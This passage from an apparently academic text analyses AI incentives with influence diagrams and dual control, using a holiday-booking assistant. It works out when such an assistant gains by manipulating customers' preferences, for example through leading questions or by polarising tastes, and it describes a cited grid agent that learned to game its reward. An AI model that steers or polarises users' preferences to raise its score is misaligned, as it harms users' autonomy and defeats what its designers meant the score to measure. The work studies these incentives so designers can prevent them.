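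The separation holds only if the assistant cannot see the by-product, here the opinion. If it can, the opinion becomes a requisite observation and lies on the path opinion → booking → score. Making the opinion match the preference perfectly would then raise the score from 0.84 to 1, so the opinion has a value of control of 0.16, all of it from better information.

The table gives the values for the examples above. The θ1 row uses the example in which the agency has only coastal holidays left.

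| Diagram | Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ0 → score ← booking | θ0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| message → θ1 → score | θ1 | Undefined | 0.4 | Yes |
| θ0 → request → score; request → booking → score | θ0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| train → punctuality score; θ0 → bonus | θ0 | 0 | 0.4 | No |
| opinion of films ← θ0 → score ← booking | Opinion of films | 0.24 | 0 | No |
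| θ0 → answer → note; answer → booking ← note; θ0 → score ← booking | Note | 0 | 0 | No |

### What the arrows leave open

A graph may admit an incentive that is not actually present. Everitt and colleagues concede in the 2019 paper that their criteria can therefore overestimate incentives. They cite Christopher Meek's theorem that variables with an open path between them are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities, and they expect it could be adapted to incentives.

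For value of information, this looks too optimistic. Suppose half of the people who prefer the mountains like climbing films, against 40 per cent of those who prefer the coast. Among all customers, 20 per cent then like the films and prefer the mountains, and 24 per cent like the films and prefer the coast. The coast is still the better booking for someone who likes the films, so learning a customer's opinion of them is worth nothing to the assistant. Small changes to these percentages wouldn't alter the best booking, so the value of information is exactly zero across a whole range of probabilities, whereas Meek's theorem would lead one to expect this only as a rare coincidence. That expectation seems safer for value of control, since a wizard is not limited to existing evidence.

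The graph doesn't show size either, so a designer comparing two assistants might find that both diagrams admit an instrumental control incentive on the person's later preference, even if one assistant has barely any influence over it.

The control tests depend on the direction of the arrows. The film example assumed that a taste for mountains makes people like climbing films. Perhaps the films give people the taste instead:

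opinion of films → θ0 → score ← booking

This diagram fits the same probabilities as the earlier one. The opinion's value of information is still 0.24, because the variable at either end of an arrow can give evidence about the other, but its value of control is no longer zero. About 92 per cent of people who dislike the films prefer the coast, so making everyone dislike them would raise the assistant's score from 0.6 to about 0.92. As with the remark about June, records alone can't show which diagram is right.

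An appendix to the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues has two diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow but give the same probabilities under every policy. Only the one whose arrow points in the true causal direction shows that the variable at the arrow's tail can have value of control. The separation between information and control is therefore only as reliable as the causal assumptions behind it, and for human tastes those assumptions are often guesses.

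The theorems also assume perfectly rational agents. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption almost always unrealistic but defend it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. They add that incentives often depend as much on the agent's beliefs as on the world itself. An assistant whose model of the world has no arrow from its messages to the person's taste would see no gain in nudging that taste, even if nudges worked. A designer would need to know both the true diagram and the one the system has learned.

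### More than one decision

The three theorems cover a single decision, but an assistant in conversation chooses many messages. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt and colleagues, describes two ways to extend the theorems. The first is to hold every decision but one fixed and analyse the remaining one. This is often unrealistic, because incentives are defined by comparing different situations, and an agent would adapt its other decisions to each. For example, if the assistant could see the person's file before its first message, it would presumably write its second message differently too. The second is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but then one can no longer tell which message an incentive belongs to.

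*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the result for value of information to soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each doesn't depend on which rules the agent followed earlier. It is always soluble if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, and it can be soluble even if the agent forgets some things.

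The test removes a nonrequisite information link, rechecks the remaining links, and repeats until all of them are requisite. Rechecking is necessary because removing one link can make another nonrequisite, but the order of removal doesn't affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved it complete for chance nodes, meaning that every remaining link from a chance node has positive value of information for some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

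The proof for one decision doesn't carry over to several. Suppose a coin is visible at each of two successive decisions, and the payoff is 1 if the second decision matches it. Seeing the coin at the first decision is unnecessary, because the second can match it anyway. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this with a payoff that requires the second decision to report the first. Their construction amounts to a game with two sealed envelopes, each containing a random bit. The first decision is which envelope will be opened before the second. The second decision is which envelope to name and what to say it contains, with one point for getting the contents right and another if the envelope's number matches the coin.

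Only the contents of the opened envelope are known for certain at the second decision. Guaranteeing both points therefore requires opening the envelope that matches the coin. If the coin is hidden at the first decision, the wrong envelope is opened half the time. The best second decision is then to name the matching envelope and guess its contents, for an expected 1.5 points, so the average falls from 2 to 1.75. For longer chains of decisions, the proof builds a tree of such games.

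Van Merwijk and colleagues apply this criterion to hidden preferences, using a model in which a person suggests actions to an AI system that doesn't know the reward. Pruning removes nothing, so every suggestion can have value of information. This formalises an earlier claim that such a system can learn about the reward from the person's orders. The same holds for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related model in which the person's own actions also change the world.

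The criterion doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. If an assistant earns a point for making its second message consistent with its first, the pruning keeps the link from the first message to the second, even though the assistant could do as well without remembering by deciding in advance to send the same pair of messages every time. Van Merwijk and colleagues also leave value of control and instrumental control incentives with several decisions to future work. For a long conversation, their theorem identifies which observations could help the assistant, but not which parts of the person it could gain by changing.

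Value of information is even harder to determine for agents that forget. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) begins with an agent that makes two decisions. It sees a coin before the first, sees only its first decision before the second, and scores 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can score 1 by using its first decision to record the coin's outcome, but without access to that decision it scores 0.5. None of the existing criteria could determine whether seeing the first decision was valuable. An assistant that forgets each session but can reread its last reply is in the same position as this agent, so a reply that records the person's preference is valuable to it.

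In the 2024 paper, Carey and colleagues prove that observations can have value of information on a wide class of insoluble diagrams, including this one. One obstacle was that a forgotten decision could pass on the answer, making the observation under test redundant. Their construction prevents this by making the secret too large for the message, for example with a two-bit secret and a one-bit message. A more general criterion, by Lee and Bareinboim, can rule out value of information on some insoluble diagrams where simpler tests fail. Carey and colleagues show that one of its conditions is necessary, but whether the whole criterion is complete remains open.

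Everitt and colleagues note that extra information can lower an agent's expected utility if other agents know that it has the information and become more cautious. For example, a customer who knows that the assistant has read their file might answer its questions more guardedly.

Their other example is the actor-critic method, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to score them by predicting the reward. The actor's payoff is the critic's score, so the actor's diagram has no path from its action through the state of the world to its payoff, and by the test it has no instrumental control incentive on the state. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. If the state included a customer's taste in holidays, an assistant trained this way could learn to change that taste.

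## Why one question can carry both incentives

With a single decision, no variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive. But in a conversation the assistant makes at least two decisions. It chooses a question (D1) and later chooses a holiday to book (D2). If the person's preference changes between the question and the booking, the assistant can influence it with D1 and gain from knowing it at D2.

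### Asking first, booking second

The diagram needs two preferences, the person's answer (A) and the score:

- θ0 → θ1 ← D1
- θ1 → A ← D1
- A → D2 ← D1
- θ1 → score ← D2

The later preference, θ1, depends on the earlier one, θ0, and on the question. The answer depends on what the person wants when they reply and on how the assistant worded the question. The assistant sees the answer and remembers what it asked when it makes the booking. The score compares the booking with θ1. If the assistant is scored on θ0 instead, an arrow from θ0 to the score replaces the one from θ1.

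Apart from the arrow into the assistant's own memory, two arrows leave D1. One goes to the answer and makes D1 a question, since a clear wording gets a more revealing reply than a vague one. The other goes to θ1 and can make D1 a nudge. A neutral question does not affect θ1, but to get an answer the assistant has to send the person something to read, and reading it might also change their mind.

Van Merwijk and colleagues define value of information for one decision at a time. The definition works for θ1 at D2 because the booking doesn't affect the preference, so a link from θ1 to D2 creates no cycle. Their criterion applies because the assistant remembers its question and the answer. The pruning doesn't remove the new link, because θ1 directly affects the score, so θ1 can have value of information at D2. At D1, the value of information for θ1 is undefined because the question affects θ1.

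D1 has the instrumental control incentive on θ1. D2, the booking, cannot have one because no path leads from it back to θ1. If we fix the rule for D2 in advance, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, we can apply the single-decision theorem to D1. With the rule "book whatever the person names", the path D1 → θ1 → score meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive on θ1.

| Incentive | At the question (D1) | At the booking (D2) |
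|---|---|---|
| Value of information for θ0 | Possible | Possible |
| Value of information for θ1 | Undefined, because the question affects θ1 | Possible |
| Instrumental control incentive on θ1 | Possible | Impossible, because the booking comes too late |

Shachter (2016) gives the two relations separate names in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*. A variable is responsive to a decision that affects it and material to a decision that improves when the decision-maker observes the variable first. Here θ1 is responsive to D1 and would be material to D2.

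So the assistant asks at D1 for the sake of what it will know at D2, and the same message can also move θ1.

In other settings, a designer can separate prediction from influence. Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider a system that predicts a share price a week ahead and earns a reward for being right. People trade on the prediction, so the system could gain by making a self-fulfilling one. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy, proposed by Armstrong in 2017, that tosses a coin for each prediction. On heads, people read the prediction and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the true price and pays the reward. The system therefore never has both the incentive to influence the price and the means to do so.

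This remedy doesn't work for a question. If the assistant withheld its question whenever the booking counted, it couldn't influence the person, but it also wouldn't get an answer.

### Influence for the score and influence for the evidence

The two-decision diagram also shows why an assistant might gain from changing θ1. Suppose the assistant has already asked its question, so that only D2 remains. The 2019 distinction is between direct control, where the path from θ1 to the score avoids D2, and control for information, where the path runs through D2. Control for information also requires a second path between θ1 and the score that is not directed and stays open given what the assistant has seen. Without this second path, θ1 would not be evidence about anything else that affects the score.

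An assistant scored on θ1 has an incentive for direct control only, which comes from the arrow θ1 → score. The path θ1 → A → D2 → score passes through the booking, but there is no second path of the required kind. Direct control includes influence that simply makes people easier to predict. If every customer comes to want the coast, the assistant can book the coast without reading their answers, and the gain still depends on the arrow from θ1 to the score.

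If the assistant is scored on θ0, the graph has no arrow from θ1 to the score. The path θ1 → A → D2 → score remains, and θ1 ← θ0 → score is now open too because the assistant can't see θ0. There is therefore an incentive to control θ1 for information. The path from the question to the score, D1 → θ1 → A → D2 → score, also passes through θ1, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on θ1 even though θ1 isn't used to compute the score.

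Suppose the agency judges each booking by what the customer wanted when they signed up. Since then, news of a landslide has put everyone off the mountains, so all customers answer "the coast" and the answer reveals nothing about θ0. If the assistant mentions that the paths have reopened, customers who used to prefer the mountains prefer them again, and the others still prefer the coast. The answers now match what people wanted when they signed up. The assistant has gained by changing θ1, but only because θ1 determines the evidence it receives.

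The graph would be the same if, instead of this seemingly harmless influence, the assistant had stirred up people's feelings to make their answers easier to read. The assistant has an incentive to influence θ1 only if the answer comes from θ1 and the booking depends on the answer. If the rule for D2 were "always book the coast", an assistant scored on θ0 would have no reason to influence θ1. It would also have no reason to do so if the person answered before the assistant could affect their preference, because the answer would then come from θ0. That order is hard to guarantee, because experiments on people suggest that asking about a preference sometimes changes it.

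### Steering and probing in control theory

Control engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, with machines instead of people. Feldbaum introduced the idea of dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960) and gave a general algorithm for finding the best strategy in *Dual control theory. IV* (1961). His *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) describes a controller that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with "directive ones" that bring the system to the required state. A driver who brakes gently on an icy road slows the car and at the same time learns how slippery the road is.

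Dynamic programming can in principle solve Feldbaum's problem by working backwards from the last decision to the first. But the computation is usually too large, as Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. Control theorists therefore looked for problems in which probing has no benefit, so that a controller can estimate and steer separately.

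Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, identified such problems with the help of the dual effect. An action has a dual effect if it changes the uncertainty about a hidden state as well as the state itself. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, restate the definition in full. The controller has no dual effect of order r, where r is at least 2, if the r-th central moment of its estimation error, given the observations, is the same whatever actions it took earlier. For r = 2, this means that

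Var(state | observations, past actions)

does not depend on the past actions. Derpich and Yüksel point out that the condition is very demanding, because it has to hold for every possible sequence of actions, including ones that no sensible controller would choose.

A dual effect differs from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns the payoff. An action may steer the state in a profitable direction without changing the uncertainty.

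### Why a known shift leaves the uncertainty unchanged

In one case, changing a preference has no effect on how well the assistant can learn it. Put the preference on a scale, with zero for indifference, positive numbers for the coast and negative numbers for the mountains. Before asking, the assistant believes that θ0 has mean m and variance P. Suppose its question shifts the preference by d, and the person reports the result with some random error e, which has variance R and doesn't depend on d:

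θ1 = θ0 + d

A = θ1 + e

The assistant chose the question and knows that its effect is d, so it can subtract d from the answer:

A − d = θ0 + e

This is exactly the answer that a neutral question would have produced, so the assistant has learned just as much about θ0. If θ0 and e have normal distributions, the remaining variance is

Var(θ0 | A) = PR / (P + R)

θ1 is θ0 plus a known number, so it has the same remaining variance, and d does not appear in the formula. With P = R = 1, the variance falls from 1 to 0.5 whether d is 0, 2 or 50. The best estimate of θ1 does depend on d, since it is m + d + (A − d − m) × P / (P + R). The shift moves the estimate without making it more or less certain. The subtraction also works without normal distributions, so there is no dual effect of any order.

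Corva describes the general version, in which the hidden state evolves linearly, the noise is normal with a fixed variance, and the controller's action is added to the state. The uncertainty update doesn't depend on the action, so every action yields the same information. In Corva's smallest example, leaving the state at 0 and pushing it to 2 each yield about 0.55 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

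An assistant in this position would learn nothing extra by nudging, so a designer could forbid nudges without leaving it less informed. Any incentive to nudge would have to come from the score. If the score falls with the squared distance between the booking and θ1, and the assistant can book a holiday at any point on the scale, its expected loss equals the remaining variance. That variance is the same for every d, so the assistant gains nothing from a shift. It could gain if satisfying some preferences scored higher than satisfying others, or if the agency sold only a few kinds of holiday.

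The argument requires the assistant to know that the whole shift was in the preference. If the wording had instead added d to what the person said without changing what they wanted, the answer would still be θ0 + d + e, but the assistant should book for θ0, not θ0 + d. An assistant that knows d but not which arrow out of D1 carried the effect cannot find out from the answer, even though its uncertainty about θ0 is the same as before.

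Bar-Shalom and Tse proved in 1974 that when a system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and there is no second-order dual effect, the best controller can act as though its current estimate were the truth. This property is called certainty equivalence. They also claimed the converse, that certainty equivalence implies the lack of a dual effect, but Derpich and Yüksel found an error in that half of the proof and gave a counterexample.

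### Shifts of unknown size

An assistant rarely knows how much a remark will move a particular person. Let u be the strength of the remark, which the assistant chooses, and let s be the person's suggestibility, which it can't see:

θ1 = θ0 + s × u

The assistant can subtract the average shift, but not the difference between this person's shift and the average. If suggestibility has variance V and is unrelated to the original preference, that difference acts as extra noise with variance u²V. The remaining variance of θ0 becomes

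P(R + u²V) / (P + R + u²V)

which grows with u. With P, R and V all equal to 1, it is 0.5 without a remark, 0.67 at strength 1 and 0.83 at strength 2. Meanwhile the remaining variance of s falls from 1 to 0.67 and then to 0.33. A stronger remark therefore tells the assistant less about what the person originally wanted and more about how easily it can influence them, which is useful if it will be writing to them again.

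*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) recommends putting unknown parameters and unknown states in one enlarged hidden state, because the controller is uncertain about both. Here that state would contain the person's preference and their suggestibility. The shift in preference is then the action multiplied by the hidden suggestibility, so it is no longer a known number that can be subtracted.

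Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a small problem of this type, in which a controller has two chances to push a quantity towards zero without knowing how strongly it responds. They split the stochastic part of the cost into two terms. The caution term rises with the size of the first push, because a larger push with an unknown effect makes the outcome less certain. The probing term falls as the push gets larger, because a larger push reveals more about the response. Caution mattered more than probing in six of their seven cases.

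The exception was when the controller's best guess was that pushing had no effect, although it could have had an effect in either direction. A controller that treated this guess as the truth didn't push at all, learned nothing and had an average cost of 24.10. The probing controller first pushed with a strength of 2.40 and brought the cost down to 18.70, while the best first push, of 1.67, would have brought it down to 17.60. The equivalent for the assistant would be a remark that might attract people to the coast or put them off. The assistant could gain by making the remark strongly to someone just to see which way their preference moved.

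### Shifts that reach only some people, and other ways the separation fails

The earlier remark about June changed the minds of only half the people who would have preferred the mountains. When someone answers "the coast" afterwards, the assistant doesn't know whether the remark changed their mind, so it doesn't know whether to correct for it.

The coast and the mountains are categories, so variance is the wrong measure of uncertainty between them. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) extends the definition of dual effect to include actions that can change the entropy of a hidden category. Entropy is 1 bit when two options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The paper's examples include a simulated self-driving car that shares a road with a person who may prefer the left or the right lane. The best policy probes people only to the extent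 that this improves the robot's expected performance.

In the holiday example, 60 per cent of people prefer the coast beforehand, so the entropy of their preference, θ0, is 0.97 bits. The remark raises that share to 80 per cent, which makes the later preference, θ1, easier to predict by lowering the entropy to 0.72 bits before anyone has answered. An honest answer to a neutral question would reveal both preferences. After the remark, an honest answer still reveals θ1 but leaves an average of 0.65 bits of uncertainty about θ0, because a quarter of the people who say "the coast" used to prefer the mountains.

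Influence can also make the earlier preference easier to recover. Suppose a message multiplies the strength of people's tastes by a factor g, so that someone who slightly prefers the coast becomes a devoted fan and someone who slightly prefers the mountains moves just as far the other way. The answer is then gθ0 + e. This is the model that Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study as the simplest one with a dual effect, though they apply it to a controller's input and not to preferences. With a noise variance of 1, the remaining variance is

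P / (1 + Pg²)

which shrinks as g grows, because strong tastes are easier to detect through the same noise. An assistant scored on θ0 could therefore gain from polarising people, even if nothing in its score rewarded strong tastes.

The noise may also depend on the preference. In a second version of Corva's example, the sensor's noise variance grows from 1 to 5 when the action pushes the state from 0 to 2, so the information from the observation falls from 0.55 nats to 0.17. Likewise, if the assistant talks a person into an unfamiliar taste, the person might describe it less reliably.

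Even a known shift has a dual effect if the person can only answer "the coast" or "the mountains". The answer shows only which side of zero the reported preference falls on. If the assistant first moves everyone far towards the coast, nearly everyone says "the coast" and the answer provides almost no information. Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses a similar measurement, which shows only the sign of the state.

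The table gives the average remaining variance of θ0 when its prior mean is 0 and P, R and V are all 1. For amplification, g is 1 plus the strength.

| Effect of the message | Form of the answer | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shift | Position on a scale | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shift of unknown size | Position on a scale | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Amplification | Position on a scale | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
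| Known shift | "The coast" or "the mountains" | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Learning stays separate from influence only when the shift is known and the person answers on a scale. Real conversations are probably more like the other rows, since people differ in how suggestible they are and often answer by picking an option.

A dual effect doesn't guarantee that the assistant gains from probing. In Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample, the first action affects how much the later measurement reveals, but zero is both the most revealing action and the best one for steering. Wang and colleagues show more generally that an action can change the remaining variance without changing the expected future cost, and then there is no reason to probe. For example, when the holiday agency has only coastal holidays left, its assistant will book the coast whatever the person answers, so it gains nothing from a more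 revealing answer.

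## One question worked out in numbers

The two-decision diagram shows that one question can involve both incentives, but we need numbers to compare their strength. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

A customer prefers the coast (A) or the mountains (B) with equal probability. The assistant earns 10 for booking the coast if the customer wants it, 6 for booking the mountains if the customer wants them, and nothing for a mismatch. Before booking, it can ask a neutral question or a leading one at no cost. The leading question changes a preference for the mountains into a preference for the coast with probability q = 0.5, and has no effect on customers who already prefer the coast. The customer truthfully names the holiday they want when they answer, so the answer reveals θ1.

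### Four cases, scored on θ1

Like Shachter and Heckerman, we can value information and influence separately by how much each changes the expected score. The neutral question provides only information. To isolate influence, we can suppose the customer reads the leading question but the reply gets lost.

- **No question.** Booking the coast earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and booking the mountains earns 3, so the assistant books the coast and expects 5.
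- **Neutral question.** The assistant books what each customer wants and expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.
- **Leading question, reply lost.** Three quarters of customers now want the coast, so booking it for everyone earns 0.75 × 10 = 7.5.
- **Leading question, reply heard.** The assistant expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.

Information alone adds 3 to the score and influence alone adds 2.5, but together they add only 4. Dividing the customers by how they would react to the leading question helps explain why the combined gain is 1.5 less than the sum of the separate gains.

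| Customers | Share | No question | Neutral question | Leading, reply lost | Leading, reply heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the coast | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prefer the mountains, would not switch | 25% | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Prefer the mountains, would switch | 25% | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 9 |

The overlap comes entirely from the customers who would switch. Information would add 6 for each of them, because the assistant would learn to book the mountains. Influence would add 10, because they would come to want the coast, which the assistant was going to book anyway. Each customer takes only one holiday, so the assistant can't get both gains. Adding them overstates the total by 6 for each customer who would switch. These customers are a quarter of the total, so the overlap is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 per customer on average.

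The joint gain of 4 therefore has three parts. Only information can earn the 1.5 from customers who wouldn't switch. Either information or influence can earn another 1.5 from those who would switch. The last 1 requires influence, because it comes from the extra 4 that each switcher pays as a coast-lover.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls two signals substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In one of its examples, two signals are worth the same amount, and having both is worth no more than having one. Hearing the reply and nudging the customer are partial substitutes in this sense, although a nudge isn't a signal.

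The gain can also be divided without overlap. *Performative Prediction* (2023) studies predictive models that change the people they make predictions about. It splits a model's success into learning, which is doing well under current conditions, and steering, which is changing people so that the same model does better. Here the rule "book whatever the customer names" earns 8 given customers' original preferences and 9 given their preferences after the leading question, so learning accounts for 3 of the gain and steering for 1. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same split for a firm's predictions and extends the distinction to objectives in general.

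This method credits the whole overlap to information. If we counted influence first, influence would get 2.5 and information would get the remaining 1.5. A designer who asks how much of an assistant's gain comes from influence could therefore reasonably be told either 1 or 2.5, so it seems safer to report the overlap separately.

### The general formulas

Let p be the probability that the person prefers A beforehand, and let a and b be the payoffs for matches on A and B. With a neutral question, the assistant expects

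pa + (1 − p)b

With the leading question, a share (1 − p)q of all customers switch from B to A. Scored on θ1, the assistant expects

pa + (1 − p)qa + (1 − p)(1 − q)b

Subtracting the neutral score from the leading one leaves

(1 − p)q(a − b)

The gain from asking the leading question instead of the neutral one is the share of customers who switch, multiplied by what each switch adds to the score. In the example, it is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If a is smaller than b, the gain is negative, so the assistant does better with the neutral question. The incentive to lead shrinks as p grows, because fewer customers are left to switch.

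The overlap has a general formula too. An assistant that can't hear the reply has to book the same holiday for everyone, so it earns the larger of pa and (1 − p)b. With a truthful reply it earns both. The reply is therefore worth the smaller of the two:

min(pa, (1 − p)b)

In the example this is min(5, 3) = 3. The leading question raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.75, after which the reply is worth min(7.5, 1.5) = 1.5. The overlap is the difference, 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which measures how much the leading question reduces the value of listening.

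Suppose the assistant already knows that a customer prefers the mountains. It earns 6 without asking anything, and a neutral question adds nothing. The leading question makes the customer equally likely to want the coast or the mountains. If the reply gets lost, the assistant does best by booking the coast, with an expected payoff of 5. If it hears the reply, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Changing the preference without hearing the reply therefore loses 1, and hearing the reply without changing the preference gains nothing, but doing both gains 2, so the two are complements. An assistant that knows what someone wants can therefore gain by making that preference uncertain and then asking about it.

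### The same question scored on θ0

If the assistant is scored on θ0 instead, it gets 0 rather than 10 when a customer who switched to the coast gets a coastal holiday. The formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) allows for this by giving each possible preference its own reward function, so the same step can receive different scores.

The neutral question still earns 8, because it doesn't change the preference. After the leading question, a quarter of customers answer "the mountains". They all wanted the mountains originally, so the assistant books a mountain holiday for them and earns 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The other three quarters answer "the coast", but only two thirds of them originally wanted it. The assistant can't tell which ones, so it has to book the same holiday for all of them. Booking the coast earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 and booking the mountains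 would earn 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so it books the coast. The leading question therefore earns 6.5 in total.

The influence has spoiled the evidence. In general, the leading question earns

(1 − p)(1 − q)b + max(pa, (1 − p)qb)

while the neutral question earns both terms inside the maximum instead of just the larger one. The leading question therefore loses to the neutral one by

min(pa, (1 − p)qb)

Here that is min(5, 1.5) = 1.5, the same as the overlap under θ1 scoring. The two figures match because both are the total of the 6 points that a neutral question would have earned from each customer who switches. Those customers instead yield 10 points each under θ1 scoring and none under θ0 scoring.

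If the reply gets lost, the leading question scores 5, the same as asking nothing, so influence alone adds no value. With a reply, the leading question scores 1.5 more than asking nothing. An assistant scored on θ0 that had no neutral wording available would therefore ask the leading question and change some people's preferences by doing so.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of information to questions and treats the person's hidden goals as fixed. In this example, its formula gives 3 for the neutral question and, provided the assistant knows that half of the people who preferred the mountains will now answer "the coast", 1.5 for the leading one. An assistant that assumed every answer faithfully reported a fixed preference would calculate 3 for both questions and have no reason to prefer the neutral wording.

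### Limiting cases

The table gives expected scores on θ1 when one or two of the numbers change.

| Case | No question | Neutral question | Leading, reply lost | Leading, reply heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 8 | 7.5 | 9 |
| q = 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| θ0 already known, q = 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Both payoffs 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| a = 20, b = 6, everyone moves to B | 10 | 13 | 6 | 6 |

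With q = 0, the "leading" question changes nobody's mind. Both formulas give zero, and the question only informs.

If the assistant already knows θ0 and the leading question always works, the question only influences the human's preference. The assistant earns 10 by asking and 8 by not asking. It doesn't need to read the reply, which will always be "the coast". Both conditions matter. With q = 0.5, the assistant would have to read the reply to find out whether the human had switched.

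Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, trained a simulated agent that can ask its parents which career is right for it. The agent plays a child moving around a small grid, and the right career is whatever the first parent it asks says. Money is worth 10 if the right career is banking, a stethoscope is worth 1 if it is medicine, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. In one version, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The agent learned to walk to the mother, ask her and then collect the money, for a score of 9.5. It could predict her answer, but the money counted in full only after it had asked her. Another agent, for which the mother's opinion counted whether or not anyone asked, went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

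If both matches score 10, the assistant has no reason to prefer one taste over another. Steering is then worth 2.5 to an assistant that can't hear the answer, since it raises the score from 5 to 7.5, but nothing to one that can, which scores 10 with either question. Steering helps here only by making customers more predictable, and a truthful answer already tells the assistant what they want. The unchanged diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive on θ1, but with these payoffs an assistant that books whatever the customer names doesn't have one.

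This result depends on reliable answers. Suppose that three replies in ten name the wrong holiday, whatever the customer prefers. After the neutral question, the assistant does best to follow the replies, which earns 7. After the leading question, it does best to ignore the replies and book the coast for everyone, which earns 7.5. Steering has value again, even with equal payoffs, once more than a quarter of the replies are wrong.

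### When a free and truthful answer comes with a loss

Now suppose a coast match is worth 20 and a mountain match 6, and the only available question mentions jellyfish, which makes everyone who hears it want the mountains. If the assistant doesn't ask, it books the coast for everyone and expects 0.5 × 20 = 10. If it asks, it hears a truthful answer, gives every customer the holiday they now want, and gets 6.

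A less alarming question could still be worth asking. If it makes a share r of the people who prefer the coast switch, the assistant's expected score is 13 − 7r, where 13 is the score for a neutral question and 7 is half of the 14 points lost on each person who switches. That is better than the score of 10 for not asking as long as r is below 3/7, about 43 per cent.

A loss from free information seems to contradict a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state it as the principle that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. The proof is that an agent who observes first can pick the best action for each thing it might observe, instead of one action for all circumstances. It can still pick the same action every time if that is best, so observing can't lower its expected utility.

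Ahmed and Salow stress the proviso that making the observation must not affect any event on which an action's success depends. It may affect only the agent's beliefs about such events. The jellyfish question breaks this proviso when the score depends on θ1.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build an assistant that computes the value of asking a question before it asks. They prove a version of the theorem for such assistants, limited to questions that "change only information". Their proof relies on the fact that an agent's beliefs after an answer, averaged over all the answers it might get, equal its beliefs beforehand. A neutral question satisfies this, because the assistant starts 50 per cent confident that the customer wants the coast and ends at 100 per cent half the time and at 0 the other half.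 The jellyfish question moves its confidence about θ1 from 50 per cent to 0 whoever answers, which no evidence about a fixed fact could predictably do.

Even after a leading question, the assistant's belief about θ0 stays the same on average. In the original example, the assistant is 50 per cent confident that the customer originally preferred the coast. Its confidence rises to two thirds after the answer "the coast", which it gets three quarters of the time, and falls to 0 after "the mountains", so the average is still 50 per cent. The theorem therefore holds when the score depends on θ0, and asking a question without a penalty can't lower the expected score. The jellyfish question leaves it unchanged. Everyone answers "the mountains", so the assistant learns nothing about θ0, books the coast and expects 10, as it would have done without asking.

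In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz discusses a reader who can see a free, accurate summary naming the villain before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The summary spoils the novel because the reader learns the answer. In the holiday example, the damage is done when the customer reads the question, so the assistant earns 6 whether or not the reply arrives. Ahmed and Salow's replacement for Good's principle fits this case well. They advise making one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever that is free, which doesn't always require finding out the answer. A booking system that somehow matched each holiday to the customer's existing taste without sending them anything would earn 13.

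An assistant scored on θ1 that understood all this would not ask. Armstrong and colleagues' agent did the same in a version of the grid where both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asks, the two careers count equally, so going straight for the money scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the nearer parent first would have scored at most 0.7, so the agent learned never to ask. Judged by what the parents would have said, it scored −0.1. For a similar reason, the holiday assistant does not ask, and it sends half of its customers on a holiday they don't want.

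## How the choice of preference to score changes the incentives

In the holiday example, an assistant scored on θ1 gained by changing people's preferences, and one scored on θ0 did better by leaving them unchanged. But each customer had only two preferences, and the assistant made only one booking. When an assistant works for someone for years, that person's preferences will change many times, and the designer has to decide which of them to use to score each action.

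### A reward function that can change

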